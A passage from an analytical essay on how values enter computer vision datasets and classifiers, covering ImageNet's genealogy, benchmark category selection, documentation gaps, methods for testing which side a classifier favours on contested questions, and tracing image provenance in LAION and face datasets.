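On the last pair, the study criticizes makers for treating the dataset as a step toward a model and giving most of their attention to the model. Hanna and colleagues point to the incentives. Peer reviewers tend to mark down papers that only introduce a dataset, and machine learning textbooks give little or no advice on building one. A young researcher who cares deeply about data might still write mostly about the model, because that is what gets published. If so, the papers are better evidence of what the field rewards than of what their authors value.

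The coding also doesn't fully support the phrase "at the expense of". It can show that dataset makers wrote about one thing and not another, but not that more of one would have meant less of the other. Pay does involve such a trade-off, since better-paid labelling costs more. But stating which countries the annotators lived in takes only one sentence, so leaving it out looks more like habit than a trade-off.

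### A genealogy of ImageNet

Coding can show that a habit is common, but not how it began. Hanna and colleagues investigated ImageNet's origins by writing a genealogy, a kind of history they take from the philosopher Michel Foucault. A genealogist starts with a practice that now seems natural and traces how it came about, looking for accidents, institutions and rejected alternatives. The team contrasts this with Crawford and Paglen's archaeology, which uncovers the assumptions in a dataset's labels but does not explain how they got there.

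Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) proposed such histories as a research programme in *Bringing the People Back In*, and the coding of the 114 papers belongs to that programme. Hanna and Denton worked on both studies, so where the studies agree, neither is independent confirmation of the other.

For the genealogy, the team chose 15 texts. Ten are research papers, slides, recorded talks and a news report by or about ImageNet's makers. The other five are later works by other people, including papers on datasets modelled on ImageNet. The team used critical discourse analysis, the study of how language supports particular arrangements of power. For each text, they asked what it presents as a problem, what it treats as too obvious to justify, and whom it leaves out. They then looked for patterns in the answers and found three recurring assumptions.

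**More data is better.** Li's early research focused on learning from very few examples, because digital pictures were scarce. The first entrants to the ImageNet contest also used methods suited to small datasets. AlexNet, the 2012 winner, had 60 million parameters, which only a very large dataset could train. Within five years, Google had an internal collection of 300 million pictures, and other groups had built counterparts of ImageNet for music and 3D shapes.

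It seems a little unfair to call the belief in bigger datasets an assumption, since they did produce better scores. But it becomes one when researchers apply it to fairness. Hanna and colleagues object to the idea that a large enough dataset will be free of bias, partly because only the companies with the most data could then fix the problem.

The 2009 paper and Li's talks imply that a picture has one plain meaning that anybody can see. The paper refers to the "accuracy" of web search results and describes the workers' task as verification. In talks, Li cited children who recognise thousands of things without being taught, and an experiment in which people described a picture after seeing it for a fraction of a second. The audience laughed when Li said that the student who wrote one of these descriptions was "not special".

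The wording is weak evidence, because anyone can call a picture of a car a wrong result for "whippet" without holding a theory of meaning. The labeling task is stronger evidence, because ImageNet's makers used the same yes-or-no task for "debtor" as for "whippet". They knew that people disagree, so they asked for more votes on Burmese cats than on cats, but they treated disagreement as error that enough votes would cancel out. That works for cat breeds, but not when two people understand a word equally well and disagree about whom it fits.

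The dataset's makers treated labelling as routine work that needed little description. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries checked the pictures, but the makers did not disclose the workers' pay or which countries most of them lived in. In a 2010 slide deck, the makers asked whether they were "exploiting chained prisoners", next to a cartoon of one. They answered with survey figures showing that most workers also had full-time jobs and that most earned less than $100 a week from Mechanical Turk. Li later called the site a "godsend".

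The makers thanked the workers and joked about them in public, but left out the facts a reader would need to judge whether the workers got a fair deal. The paper on Visual Genome, a later dataset that Li supervised, gives more detail. According to Smits and Wevers, it states that workers could earn $6 to $8 an hour if they worked without a break, when the federal minimum wage was $7.25.

The genealogy's best evidence concerns the alternatives that ImageNet's makers rejected. They first hired undergraduates, until Jia Deng, one of the makers, calculated that the job would take them 19 years. They then considered having a program do part of the sorting, but decided against it because the program's mistakes would have limited the quality of the labels. These decisions show that they cared about speed, cost and accurate labels. The categories came from WordNet. Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist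 who worked on WordNet, told Li about an abandoned plan to find one picture for every concept in it, and Li took up the idea on a much larger scale. The genealogy has no record of the team comparing WordNet's categories with another list, which supports the view that they inherited the categories rather than chose them.

The method has some obvious weaknesses. It has no codebook, so a second reader of the same 15 texts might find different themes. The team also extends its findings to large vision datasets in general, although nearly all of its evidence concerns ImageNet and datasets modeled on it. The team left out texts by the annotators, partly because hardly any exist, so finding out how the workers saw their task would require interviews and fieldwork.

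### How six benchmarks got their categories

Smits and Wevers test some of the same ideas on more than one dataset. They compare the papers that introduced six benchmarks between 2004 and 2020: Caltech 101, Caltech 256, PASCAL VOC, ImageNet, MS COCO and Google's Open Images. In each they follow five steps:

- choosing a task, such as naming what a picture shows or drawing a box around each object
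- choosing categories
- collecting pictures
- labelling them
- evaluating models on the result

The datasets' makers present these steps as a sequence, each following from the one before. Smits and Wevers argue that the later steps often determined the earlier ones, and above all that the available pictures determined the categories.

The makers of Caltech 101 found their categories by flipping through a dictionary. For Caltech 256, they began with 304 categories and dropped 48 because they couldn't download enough good pictures. The remaining categories include Cartman, a character from the television cartoon *South Park*. Smits and Wevers reasonably suspect that Cartman was included because pictures of him were easy to find in 2007.

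To choose categories for MS COCO, its makers combined PASCAL VOC's 20 categories with words from a list of 1,200 names for visible objects, and asked children aged four to eight which objects they regularly saw. The makers then rated each candidate from 1 to 5 for how common it was, how useful for practical applications and how different from the rest. Finally, they removed every category for which they could not easily get more than 5,000 pictures. This limited the list to common things that many people had also photographed and put online. Someone who read only about the children and the vote would miss this limit and think that the list reflects what people commonly see.

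Collecting images through a search engine favours things with plain names, because the engine matches words. A search for "zebra" finds zebras, but a search for "philanthropist" finds whatever somebody has captioned that way. Drawing boxes around objects rules out more categories. Open Images has 19,794 labels for whole pictures, which came from an automatic classifier, but its makers kept only 600 for boxes, choosing those that they "deemed important" and that had a clear outline. ImageNet's organisers had dropped "New Zealand beach" for the same reason. Both steps push datasets towards solid, separate, easily named objects and away from events, relationships and moods.

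Four of the six benchmarks draw mainly on Flickr, which peaked around 2010 and has since lost much of its traffic to Instagram and Snapchat. Smits and Wevers call the result a temporal bias and note that three of the benchmarks have an iPod category. That category hardly encodes a value, since no open social question involves iPods, but the bias could matter more for clothing or family life, where people's ideas of what is normal change.

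Smits and Wevers also think that Crawford and Paglen see too much political intention in dataset categories and too little chaos. The dictionary and Cartman examples do look chaotic, but voting on which objects are useful is a deliberate value judgement, and so is listing labels that somebody deemed important. Convenient choices can also favour one point of view without anyone intending it, as when ImageNet's makers collected anglers' photographs of fish.

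Evaluation also involves a value judgement about whose way of seeing sets the standard. In 2015 the winning program in the ImageNet contest had an error rate of 3.57%, and newspapers reported that computers now recognised pictures better than people. The human error rate in that comparison, 5.1%, came from an experiment with two people, who had to pick from 1,000 categories, many of them breeds of dog. Smits and Wevers conclude that people are learning to see like machines rather than the reverse. This is overstated, but it does describe the workers on MS COCO, whose labels its makers discarded if they performed badly on a narrow, repetitive task.

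### What makers leave out

When a coder enters "No" for consent because a paper doesn't mention it, the dataset's makers may not have asked anyone. They may instead have asked but cut the sentence to fit a page limit, or thought it too routine to report. Checking the dataset's website and terms of use as well makes the page limit a less likely explanation, but cannot distinguish between the other two. An omission is therefore weak evidence of what the makers did. It is better evidence of what they expected readers and reviewers to look for, particularly when hundreds of teams omit the same thing.

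Stated aims, by contrast, may make choices sound more principled than they were, because makers have every reason to present them that way. The best check within a paper is to compare the stated reasons with the procedure, as with MS COCO's final selection. Beyond the paper, a critic can ask the makers, count what is in the dataset, or reconstruct how a model was developed from the traces its developers left in public.

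### Whether documentation has improved

A standard form would make omissions easier to interpret, because a blank answer to a direct question is harder to explain away. The best-known form is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) outlines its questions. Who created the dataset, for what purpose and on whose behalf? Did the data about people come directly from them or from third parties? Did they consent, and can they withdraw? Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? Other teams have since designed alternative forms, including data cards, data statements and CrowdWorkSheets, which cover annotation by crowd workers.

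Studies from 2025 still found large gaps in dataset documentation. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked 100 popular datasets in four online repositories. Information was especially scarce on the context of data collection and on how makers had processed the data. Scorția, in a student thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined 60 datasets from the most-cited papers at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and found that makers had left out nearly 30% of the relevant information about annotation. They often did not report how they had screened and trained annotators.

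Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025), in *TEDI*, used 143 questions to assess the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices, many of them made up of video. Few makers had documented consent, privacy or harmful content, though those who had recorded people directly or used crowdsourcing were more likely to do so than those who had scraped the web. The scoring improves on yes-or-no coding because it has a separate answer for claims that come with evidence. Makers who write that taking part was voluntary get a "yes", which becomes a "yes with evidence" if they also reproduce the message they sent to participants. Hutiri and colleagues stress that even a "yes with evidence" describes the documentation and does not confirm that the dataset meets the standard.

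None of these studies can show whether documentation has improved or worsened since 2021, because their questions and samples differ from those of Scheuerman and colleagues. A fair comparison would apply the 2021 codebook to image datasets from before and after datasheets appeared. As Hutiri and colleagues note, no global standard requires dataset makers to document any particular fact, and filling in the record for older datasets would take a great deal of work. The original paper may remain the only documentation for many of these older datasets.

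## Testing which side of a contested question a classifier takes

The simplest way to find out how a classifier will label new pictures on a contested question is to show it pictures from both sides and count how many it recognises from each. Papers and histories about its training dataset record only what the dataset's makers wrote and decided.

Penman and colleagues ran this test on classifiers trained on ImageNet. They wrote the study for a 2020 conference on fairness and accountability in computing but didn't post it online until 2024. Their classifiers therefore predate CLIP, and the results may not hold for newer models. The procedure still works on any system that labels images.

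### From a category to a value

A classifier's decision boundary separates the pictures that get a label from those that don't. The tester starts by looking for a category whose boundary bears on an open question. For most labels, hardly anyone outside computer vision cares where the boundary falls. Penman and colleagues examined ImageNet's training and validation pictures as well as the classifiers, and identified 118 categories whose boundaries bear on open questions, such as what counts as nutritious or what it means to be modest.

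The wording of a label can favour one side of a contested question. For example, the label list that Hugging Face publishes gives "man-eater" as another name for the great white shark. Auditors can find such wording by reading the list, but they have to test the classifier to find out whether it favours a side when the label seems neutral. People disagree about how hens should live, for instance, and a classifier might recognise a hen in a farmyard more readily than one in a wire cage.

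Next, the tester collects rival test sets, one for each side of the question. For hens, these could be 50 photographs of birds in farmyards and 50 of birds in cages. All 100 birds are hens by any dictionary definition, so a classifier that favoured neither view of farming would do about equally well on both sets. The tester runs the classifier on both and compares the results. Using this method, Penman and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained classifiers enact at least seven values.

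The number of values, seven, can't be compared directly with the number of categories, 118, because one value can involve several categories. Anyone who repeats the exercise should also allow for false alarms. A tester who compared rival sets for all 118 categories, and accepted any gap with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, would expect about six such gaps even if the classifier treated both sides the same, so the size of each gap matters more than the number of gaps.

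Finally, the tester asks what a gap means where people use the classifier. Penman and colleagues call their method for doing this rhetorical, because rhetoric is the study of how communication affects particular audiences in particular situations. If a supermarket uses the hen classifier to pick photographs for its egg boxes, customers will see farmyards, which makes the industry look better than it is. If government inspectors use it to count birds and investigate farms where the count is lower than the farmer's own figure, the same weakness means they will mostly investigate farms with cages. The gap would hardly matter in an app for naming garden birds.

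The study relates values to both social bias and accuracy. Like social bias, values in a classifier can affect social life in ways its makers never planned. But a value can also be welcome. Many people would be glad, for example, if software treated the farmyard as the normal place for a hen. The tester measures accuracy, and a gap in accuracy between two sets of pictures is evidence of a value only if the sets represent two sides of an open question and the tester can rule out more ordinary explanations.

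Penman and colleagues found no simple relation between how often a training set shows something and how well a classifier recognises it. This is plausible because a classifier learns whatever separates one category from all the others. If cages appeared in no other category, a few pictures of caged hens might teach it to associate wire with hens. It might also do badly on a common kind of hen that looked like a cock, which has its own category. A developer therefore can't infer a classifier's values from counts of its training pictures, or be sure of removing a value by evening out those counts.

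### Forty-five hens and ten hens

Suppose, to invent some figures, that the classifier answers "hen" for 45 of the 50 farmyard pictures and for only 10 of the 50 cage pictures. The recognition rates are 90% and 20%, a difference of 70 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{50} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{50}} \approx 0.071$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, from 56 to 84 points. Luck in the choice of pictures is a poor explanation for a gap that large. But the formula assumes 100 independent pictures. If all the cage pictures are frames from one film of one barn, they are closer to a single observation than to fifty, and the tester needs more barns.

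Even with enough barns, the gap doesn't prove that the classifier favours farmyards as such. Caged hens may be rare in the training set or harder to see, or the two sets of photographs may differ in style.

If people who photograph hens mostly keep them in gardens, and the classifier learned from their photographs, rarity explains how the preference arose. Unlike the other two explanations, it doesn't show that there is no preference.

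Visual difficulty is another plausible explanation for the classifier's results, because wire hides parts of the bird, cages are crowded, and barns are dark. *ImageNet-X* added human annotations for sixteen factors, including pose, background and lighting, to the whole ImageNet validation set, then examined the mistakes of 2,200 models. The models failed in consistent ways whatever their design or training method. To check for visual difficulty, a tester could annotate the hen pictures for the same factors and compare only those that match on them.

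An even better test changes only one thing. The tester could photograph the farmyard hens again through a sheet of wire. If the classifier now recognised only 15 of 50, the wire alone would account for 60 of the 70 percentage points. The remaining gap of 10 points would have a margin of error of about 17 points in each direction, so it might be due to chance. If the classifier still recognised 40 of 50, the wire would explain little, and the tester would have to look at the rest of the scene.

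Software can now make such changes without new photographs. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that investigates what a classifier relies on. One of its tools finds the 15 ImageNet pictures for which the classifier is most confident in a label. Another edits a picture by following a written instruction, such as "replace the wire floor with grass", and the agent then checks how much the classifier's confidence changes. The edits also need checking, because an editing program might tidy up the bird's feathers while replacing the floor.

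Running more classifiers is of limited use as a check, because different classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. If 40 models all miss the caged hens, a quirk of one model is an unlikely explanation, but the same background could be causing all 40 to fail. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* took one model from each of 40 design families, divided them into two halves with a similar spread of strong and weak models, and found that a pairing of object and background that is hard for some classifiers is also hard for others. *ImageNet Suffers from Dichotomous Data Difficulty* found that models with very different designs and training methods end up with similar decision boundaries. According to *Trivial or impossible*, a summary of research on the same phenomenon, all the models tested got 48.2% of ImageNet pictures right and all got another 14.3% wrong, so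 they differed on only 37.5%. A value or blind spot in one ImageNet classifier will therefore probably appear in another.

Differences in style between two sets of pictures are easy to overlook. For example, pictures of caged hens may come mostly from campaigners' hidden cameras, while most pictures of farmyards were taken by hobbyists with better equipment. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, and found that the standard networks of the time classified them by texture far more often than people did. A network trained on Google's Open Images had much the same tendency. Researchers still argue over how far this holds, but a classifier could plausibly fail to recognise hens in grainy film that it would have recognised in a sharp photograph. Photographing both sets with the same camera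 would avoid this problem.

### Finding the boundary with ambiguous pictures

Two rival sets show which side a classifier favors, but not where its boundary between them lies. *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (Hu, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) located such a boundary using pictures that change gradually from a duck into a rabbit.

The team made the pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a program that generates images from text with the help of CLIP. They mixed CLIP's vectors for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions, from 30% to 70% rabbit. They also used six settings of the guidance scale, which controls how closely the program follows its prompt. They made ten pictures for each combination, 300 in total.

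Twenty people saw every picture for half a second and then chose "duck" or "rabbit". The team excluded one person with unrealistic response patterns. Eight ImageNet classifiers processed the same pictures, and the team compared their probabilities for ImageNet's duck and rabbit categories. For both people and classifiers, the team then fitted a curve that, leaving aside an allowance for careless answers, has the form

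$$P(\text{rabbit} \mid \alpha) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\alpha - \alpha_0)}}$$

Here α₀ is the boundary, the mixture at which "duck" and "rabbit" are equally likely, and β sets how abruptly the answers change around it. At a guidance scale of 7.5, people's boundary was at 48% rabbit. The classifiers' boundaries ranged from about 40% to 45.5%, so all eight switched to "rabbit" at a lower proportion of rabbit than people did. People's boundary was also closer to the midpoint at each of the other five settings. A second experiment, with elephants and rabbits, gave a similar but smaller difference, except that the oldest classifier, AlexNet, was biased towards elephants.

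The classifiers also seemed to switch more abruptly than people, but the evidence for this is weaker. Many of the published confidence intervals for the curve's steepness don't contain the corresponding estimates, which suggests a problem in the calculation.

Hu and colleagues leave open whether the classifiers lean towards rabbits because of their training or because of some property of the generated pictures. The label list may also contribute. For "rabbit", the team could use three fairly ordinary categories: wood rabbit, hare and Angora. For "duck", they used "drake", a male duck, and "red-breasted merganser", a single species, so an ordinary female duck fits neither.

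The design used for ducks and rabbits could also test a contested social question, using pictures that range from modest to immodest clothing. CLIP's midpoint would be a poor standard here, because there is no reason to think that halfway between two phrases is neutral. A tester could instead ask religious and secular viewers to sort the same pictures. Showing which group's boundary is closer to the classifier's would be more informative than showing a gap between two sets.

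### Which paintings count as political

A tester can type the contested category directly into CLIP and similar models. Boisnard (2026) did this in *Ethology of Latent Spaces* to find out which works of art three models associate with politics. The corpus was 301 mostly Western works from the fifteenth to the twentieth century. The models were OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP (a version trained on part of LAION-5B) and SigLIP, which Google trained on a private dataset.

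For each model, Boisnard took the vectors for two phrases, "apolitical neutral" and "political engaged", and subtracted the first from the second. The result is a direction in the model's space. A work's score is its position along that direction:

$$s = u \cdot (v_{\text{political}} - v_{\text{apolitical}})$$

where *u* is the vector for the picture. Boisnard counted works with a positive score as politically engaged. By this measure, SigLIP classed 59.4% of the corpus as political, OpenAI's CLIP 33.3% and OpenCLIP 4%.

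SigLIP gave its two highest political scores to African masks. OpenAI's CLIP put African masks on the apolitical side and works by avant-garde painters such as Otto Dix on the political side. The few works that OpenCLIP rated as political were mainly nudes and photographs of people on the margins of society. On another axis, from words like "aesthetic" to words like "colonialism", SigLIP placed 9.2% of the works on the colonial side and OpenCLIP placed 81.8%.

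Boisnard argues that no ground truth exists for whether a Vermeer is political, so the way to find a model's leanings is to compare it with other models. That method suits an open question well, but the percentages are weaker evidence than they look because they depend on where zero falls. The scores are tiny (the highest for any mask was 0.052), and adding the same small amount to every picture's score could move half the corpus across zero without changing how the model ranks the works from least to most political.

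Boisnard's own test with brightness suggests that this may have happened. OpenAI's CLIP placed 97.7% of the works on the bright side of an axis from "darkness" to "luminosity", and ranked neon works photographed against black among the brightest. The 97.7% figure isn't a credible estimate of how much Western art is bright. The order of the works within one model is safer evidence, since a uniform shift can't affect it. SigLIP's ranking of African masks above every other work would be a real position on what makes art political if it held under different wording, but Boisnard doesn't report trying synonyms for the two phrases.

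The explanation is even less certain. Boisnard suggests that captions for African art more often mention colonialism or resistance, while captions for Western art focus on technique. This is plausible, but Google has not released SigLIP's training data, so nobody outside the company can check it. The explanation also doesn't fit well with SigLIP's low share of "colonial" works.

### Survey questions and dilemmas in pictures

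Newer multimodal models, which take pictures and text together and reply in words, can answer questions about values directly. *ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) turns questions from the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries about their attitudes, into pairs of pictures showing the two extreme answers. The model receives a country's name, the question and the two pictures, and must choose the picture that better matches what people in that country tend to think.

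The pairs are rival sets matched with unusual care. One AI agent planned a scene, an image generator drew a neutral version, a second agent edited it into two opposite versions, and a third agent checked the result. The two pictures therefore share the same people, room and style. In an automatic comparison of methods, pairs made this way with OpenAI's models scored 1.98 out of 2 for matching in everything except the intended contrast. Pairs whose pictures were generated separately from a shared plan scored 1.18, though they expressed the answers slightly more clearly. After human review, the team kept 224 of 290 questions, each with two pairs.

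The team tested six models on 13 countries. When the models chose between written answers, they matched the survey 72.8% of the time on average. When they chose between pictures, the average fell to 62.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 70.2% with pictures. Accuracy stayed lower even when a model correctly identified which answer each picture showed, so misread pictures explain only part of the drop. All six models are small or mid-sized, and larger ones might do better.

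High accuracy here means that a model can predict what people in Kenya or Japan tend to think. Even a model with perfect accuracy might not favour their views, or any side's. To test for values in Penman and colleagues' sense, an auditor could reuse the same pairs without naming a country and ask the model which picture shows a better family or a fairer workplace.

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked models for their own choices in moral dilemmas, which it presented as plain text, as captions and as images. One part of the study changed a single feature of the dilemma at a time. In one set of dilemmas, the model could save several people only by harming someone else as a means to that end. The study measured the log odds of acting, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the model chooses to act. The log odds are negative when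 the model usually refuses.

With plain text, the models generally refused. They were more willing to cause the harm when given captions, and still more willing when given images. The same happened when acting would benefit the one who acted. Captions are also text, so part of the change must come from how the dilemma is described rather than from the presence of a picture. A company that tests a model's values only in writing could therefore misjudge how the model will behave when given photographs.

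### What a successful person looks like

Unlike a classifier, an image generator given the prompt "a successful person" has to show a particular person doing something in a particular place. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examines what four generators draw, starting from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of human values, where a "value" is an ideal such as success, care or freedom. It is an open question what living up to such an ideal looks like.

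Schwartz's list has 56 items. The team added related ones, such as "generous" and "caring", to reach 70, and wrote two prompts for each, such as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person". Each generator produced 50 pictures per prompt, for a total of 28,000. Another AI model described the people, clothes, objects, setting and action in every picture. The team then grouped similar descriptions and found 121 recurring types of scene, which fell into 56 broader situations, such as office work. Of 100 descriptions the team checked by hand, 83 captured the fine details and 17 were less detailed but still correct.

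To measure variety, the team used the effective number of scenes,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_c \pi_c^2}$$

where π is the share of pictures that show scene *c*. If all 50 pictures show the same scene, the number is 1, and if they spread evenly over ten scenes, it is 10. Unlike a plain count, it stays low when one scene dominates and a few others turn up once. For the positive prompts it averaged 4.69 types of scene, or 3.50 situations.

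Of the pictures of a successful person, 62.8% showed a man in a suit at an office desk. In the pictures of pleasure, the three most common scenes were a woman in swimwear on a beach (27.7%), a woman lounging in a silk robe with wine (15.8%) and a woman drinking a cocktail by the sea (14.3%). In the pictures of "creative" people, 86.7% of the figures were male. Adults made up 91.4% of the figures for positive prompts, and children almost never appeared on their own.

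De Rosa Palmini and colleagues compared this with a cross-cultural study in which people listed typical situations where each value matters to them. The human answers had an effective number of 15.2 situations, against 3.46 for the generators. People associated success with exams and athletic training as well as careers. The comparison favors the human answers a little, because it sets answers from many people in several countries against the output of single models, and written situations against pictures of one kind of person. A single illustrator asked to draw a successful person fifty times might well repeat the suit and desk too.

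Still, the pictures reflect a view of what success is. The man in the suit can't be explained as a recognition error, such as a failed attempt to draw a successful midwife. The team also broadened the range of pictures by supplying scene descriptions alongside the original prompt, so the narrow range is at least partly a default that developers could change.

### Is a failure to recognise something a value?

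With a classifier, it is harder to dismiss the objection that an apparent value is only a recognition error. A classifier that misses a caged hen may be bad at recognizing animals behind wire, in which case calling the error a value would mistake a technical weakness for a moral stance.

Computer vision researchers tend to treat disputed category boundaries as a question of how to score a benchmark. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed by hand the mistakes that remain on ImageNet now that the largest models exceed 90% accuracy. Peychev, Müller and colleagues point out that so many ImageNet labels are wrong or ambiguous that plain accuracy has become a poor measure of progress, and that the best models exceed 95% with newer sets of labels. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* found that people accept many answers that the benchmark counts as mistakes.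 Some of the values a classifier appears to encode will surely disappear once the labels are corrected.

The usual reply is that the effect is the same whatever the cause. Riccio (2025), in a doctoral thesis, examined how software that screens pictures for social media platforms assesses the "obscenity" of nudes in works of art, and argued that such systems need more transparency and cultural sensitivity. If a platform removes a painter's work, the painter loses an audience, and the platform has in effect taken a side in an old dispute about art and decency. This is true whether the software learned a strict standard for nudity or just can't tell painted skin from photographed skin.

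This reply is right about the painter. Penman and colleagues' definition of a value doesn't require an intention or a particular cause. It also doesn't make every mistake a value, since a classifier that fails on blurred pictures of teapots takes no side in anything. But the reply holds only if someone actually uses the classifier, because one that stays on a researcher's laptop affects no one. Few people use a classifier with ImageNet's original 1,000 labels for anything but research, so a test on such a model is best taken as a warning about what models derived from it might do.

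The developer needs to know why a classifier flags a painting. If the software can't distinguish paint from skin, better training pictures should fix the problem without anyone having to decide what counts as obscene. If it recognises the painting as a painting and still flags it, more pictures of the same kind won't help, and the company has to decide what it wants to allow.

A tester can often find out whether a classifier failed to recognise something or recognised it but didn't apply the label. Where the category is itself a judgement, like "healthy" or "obscene", the tester can check separately whether the model recognises the food or the painting. With a plain noun like "hen", the same label reflects both recognition and judgement, so the tester has to look inside the network. One way is to train a second, very simple classifier on the network's internal numbers to tell caged hens from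 other caged animals. If the simple classifier succeeds, the network had already distinguished caged hens but had learned not to label them "hen". If it fails, the network probably never picked out the bird behind the wire, which is a technical fault even if it suits the supermarket selling the eggs.

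## Tracing where images came from and whether anyone agreed

A classifier that fails to detect caged hens may have been trained on hobbyists' photographs, campaigners' films or an egg company's advertisements. An auditor can't tell which from test results alone and has to trace where the training images came from. Tracing them can also show whether the people who took the images, or who appear in them, agreed to their use.

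### What an auditor reconstructs

An auditor usually starts with the dataset's files and its paper and works backwards:

- Source sites: if the dataset stores web addresses, a program can count how many pictures came from each site.
- Search terms: the paper may give them, as ImageNet's did. Datasets built from a web archive have no search terms, so the auditor looks at the filters instead.
- Dates: the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, shows when it first saved an address. Some picture files also hold Exif data, which cameras add automatically and which can include the time and place.
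- Licences: the photographer's licence for the picture, the website's terms and the dataset maker's own licence can all differ.
- Consent: did anyone ask the people in the pictures, or only the copyright holders?
- Copies and derived datasets: who has reused the pictures since, and for what?

For most datasets of people, few of these questions can be answered from the public record. In *From Human to Data to Dataset*, Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023) adapted the codebook from the earlier study of 114 datasets to examine 125 datasets of people, all built from public sources. Of these, 98 took pictures from websites and 22 took them from earlier datasets. The creators of only two datasets mentioned consent. One group had asked 50 Facebook users, but perhaps not the friends who also appeared in the pictures, and the other had asked copyright holders. Of the 109 datasets with pictures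 from the web, 73 came with no mention of the pictures' original licences, though their creators may still have checked them.

### From a cricket club's page to a table of links

Large image-text datasets make this work harder because their makers discard most of the evidence. Suppose a village cricket club put a photograph of its captain on its website in 2016. The page has a match report, the photographer's name and a notice forbidding reuse. The image file is on a hosting company's server, and the page's code contains the file's address and the alt-text "Club captain batting in the June final". The photograph could reach LAION-5B by the route Schuhmann and colleagues describe.

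| Step | What happens | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving | Common Crawl saves the page in one of its roughly monthly snapshots | Any later change to the page, such as a stricter notice |
| Extraction | A program reads Common Crawl's metadata files and copies the image address and the alt-text | The page's address, the match report, the photographer's name and the notice |
| Filtering | About 300 small computers download the pictures, and programs drop tiny files, texts under five characters and pairs that CLIP scores as poor matches | Pictures with missing or indirect descriptions, perhaps including "Our finest hour" |
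| Release | LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, publishes the image address, the text, the picture's size and a few automatic scores | The picture itself and the date of the snapshot |
| Use | A developer's program downloads the picture from its address | Any picture that someone has since deleted, moved or blocked |

*LAION-400M* (2021) describes much the same route for the group's earlier dataset.

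Extraction does the most to obscure what an image's owner allowed. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, tried to look up the terms of use behind DataComp CommonPool, a similar dataset of 12.8 billion pairs. They examined the 50 web domains that supplied the most English-captioned pictures in a small version of the dataset. Of the pictures from those domains, 27.1% came from content delivery networks, which store copies of files for other sites, and 18.6% came from website hosting services. The terms on Amazon's storage domain, for instance, don't show what the cricket club allowed.

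In principle, an auditor could search Common Crawl's old snapshots for every page that used the image address. But each recent snapshot covers about three billion pages, and the search might find several pages with different notices. Publishing the page's address in the first place would have been much easier.

Links do have one advantage for the club. If the club deletes the photograph, nobody who downloads the dataset afterwards will get a copy. But developers who downloaded the photograph earlier still have theirs, and the alt-text remains in the table.

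### ImageNet rebuilt from captions

Two web datasets with the same categories can show quite different things because their makers selected the pictures differently. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) tested how much selection matters by rebuilding the 1,000-category version of ImageNet from LAION-400M, using only the captions to choose pictures.

A picture qualified for a category if its caption contained one of the synset's words and was close enough in meaning to the synset's name and definition. The second condition excluded captions that used the word in another sense. The researchers measured closeness by the cosine similarity of CLIP's text vectors, with a threshold of 0.82. About 21 million captions met the first condition. The second condition and some further cleaning left 822,000 pictures in 915 categories, which make up the dataset called LAIONet.

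Classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 percentage points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet's validation pictures. LAIONet's pictures did not seem harder in general, since CLIP's accuracy on the two sets differed by only about 2%. Shirali and Hardt caution that this comparison may make LAIONet look easier than it is, because CLIP helped select its pictures.

They then measured how alike the pictures within each category were. For a category with *n* pictures and CLIP vectors *u*, the average similarity is

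$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(u_i, u_j)$$

A category of near-identical studio shots would have a similarity score close to 1. In almost two-thirds of categories, LAIONet's pictures were significantly less alike than ImageNet's, and the classifiers did worst in the categories where the difference was largest.

Shirali and Hardt attribute the difference to the workers who looked at ImageNet's candidate pictures and voted on them. If nearly every worker has to recognise a whippet for a picture to be included, a photo of one asleep under a blanket is likely to be left out, even if its owner captioned it correctly. Selecting by caption alone wouldn't exclude the photo for looking unusual.

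Their best evidence comes from ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of ImageNet's test pictures in three versions. An earlier version of the paper, *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023), gives the details. On average, 73% of workers had accepted each picture in the loosest version, and 93% in the strictest. The loosest version was about as varied as LAIONet, and the stricter ones looked more like ImageNet. In another experiment, the pair matched captions recovered for part of ImageNet to the LAION pictures with the closest captions. Those LAION pictures were more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of categories.

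The comparison with LAIONet is less controlled than the one between the versions of ImageNetV2. LAION's pictures come from different sites and mostly later years. LAION's makers had also removed pictures that CLIP scored as a poor match for their captions, so the pictures themselves did affect the selection. But ImageNetV2 shows that the voting rule alone can change what a category looks like.

If an audit finds that a dataset shows a narrow range of hens, the cause may be the rule that only obvious hens count, rather than a lack of variety on the web. Selecting images by caption can add variety, but it doesn't make the dataset neutral. This method removes the workers' idea of a typical hen but keeps the web authors' ideas about which hens to photograph and how to describe them.

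### Face datasets that outlive their withdrawal

If a dataset shows people, the auditor also has to trace the images into other datasets. Scheuerman's team found that 101 of the 125 datasets contained ordinary people, not only celebrities or public figures. Anyone could download 75 of them without filling in a form, so there is no record of who has a copy.

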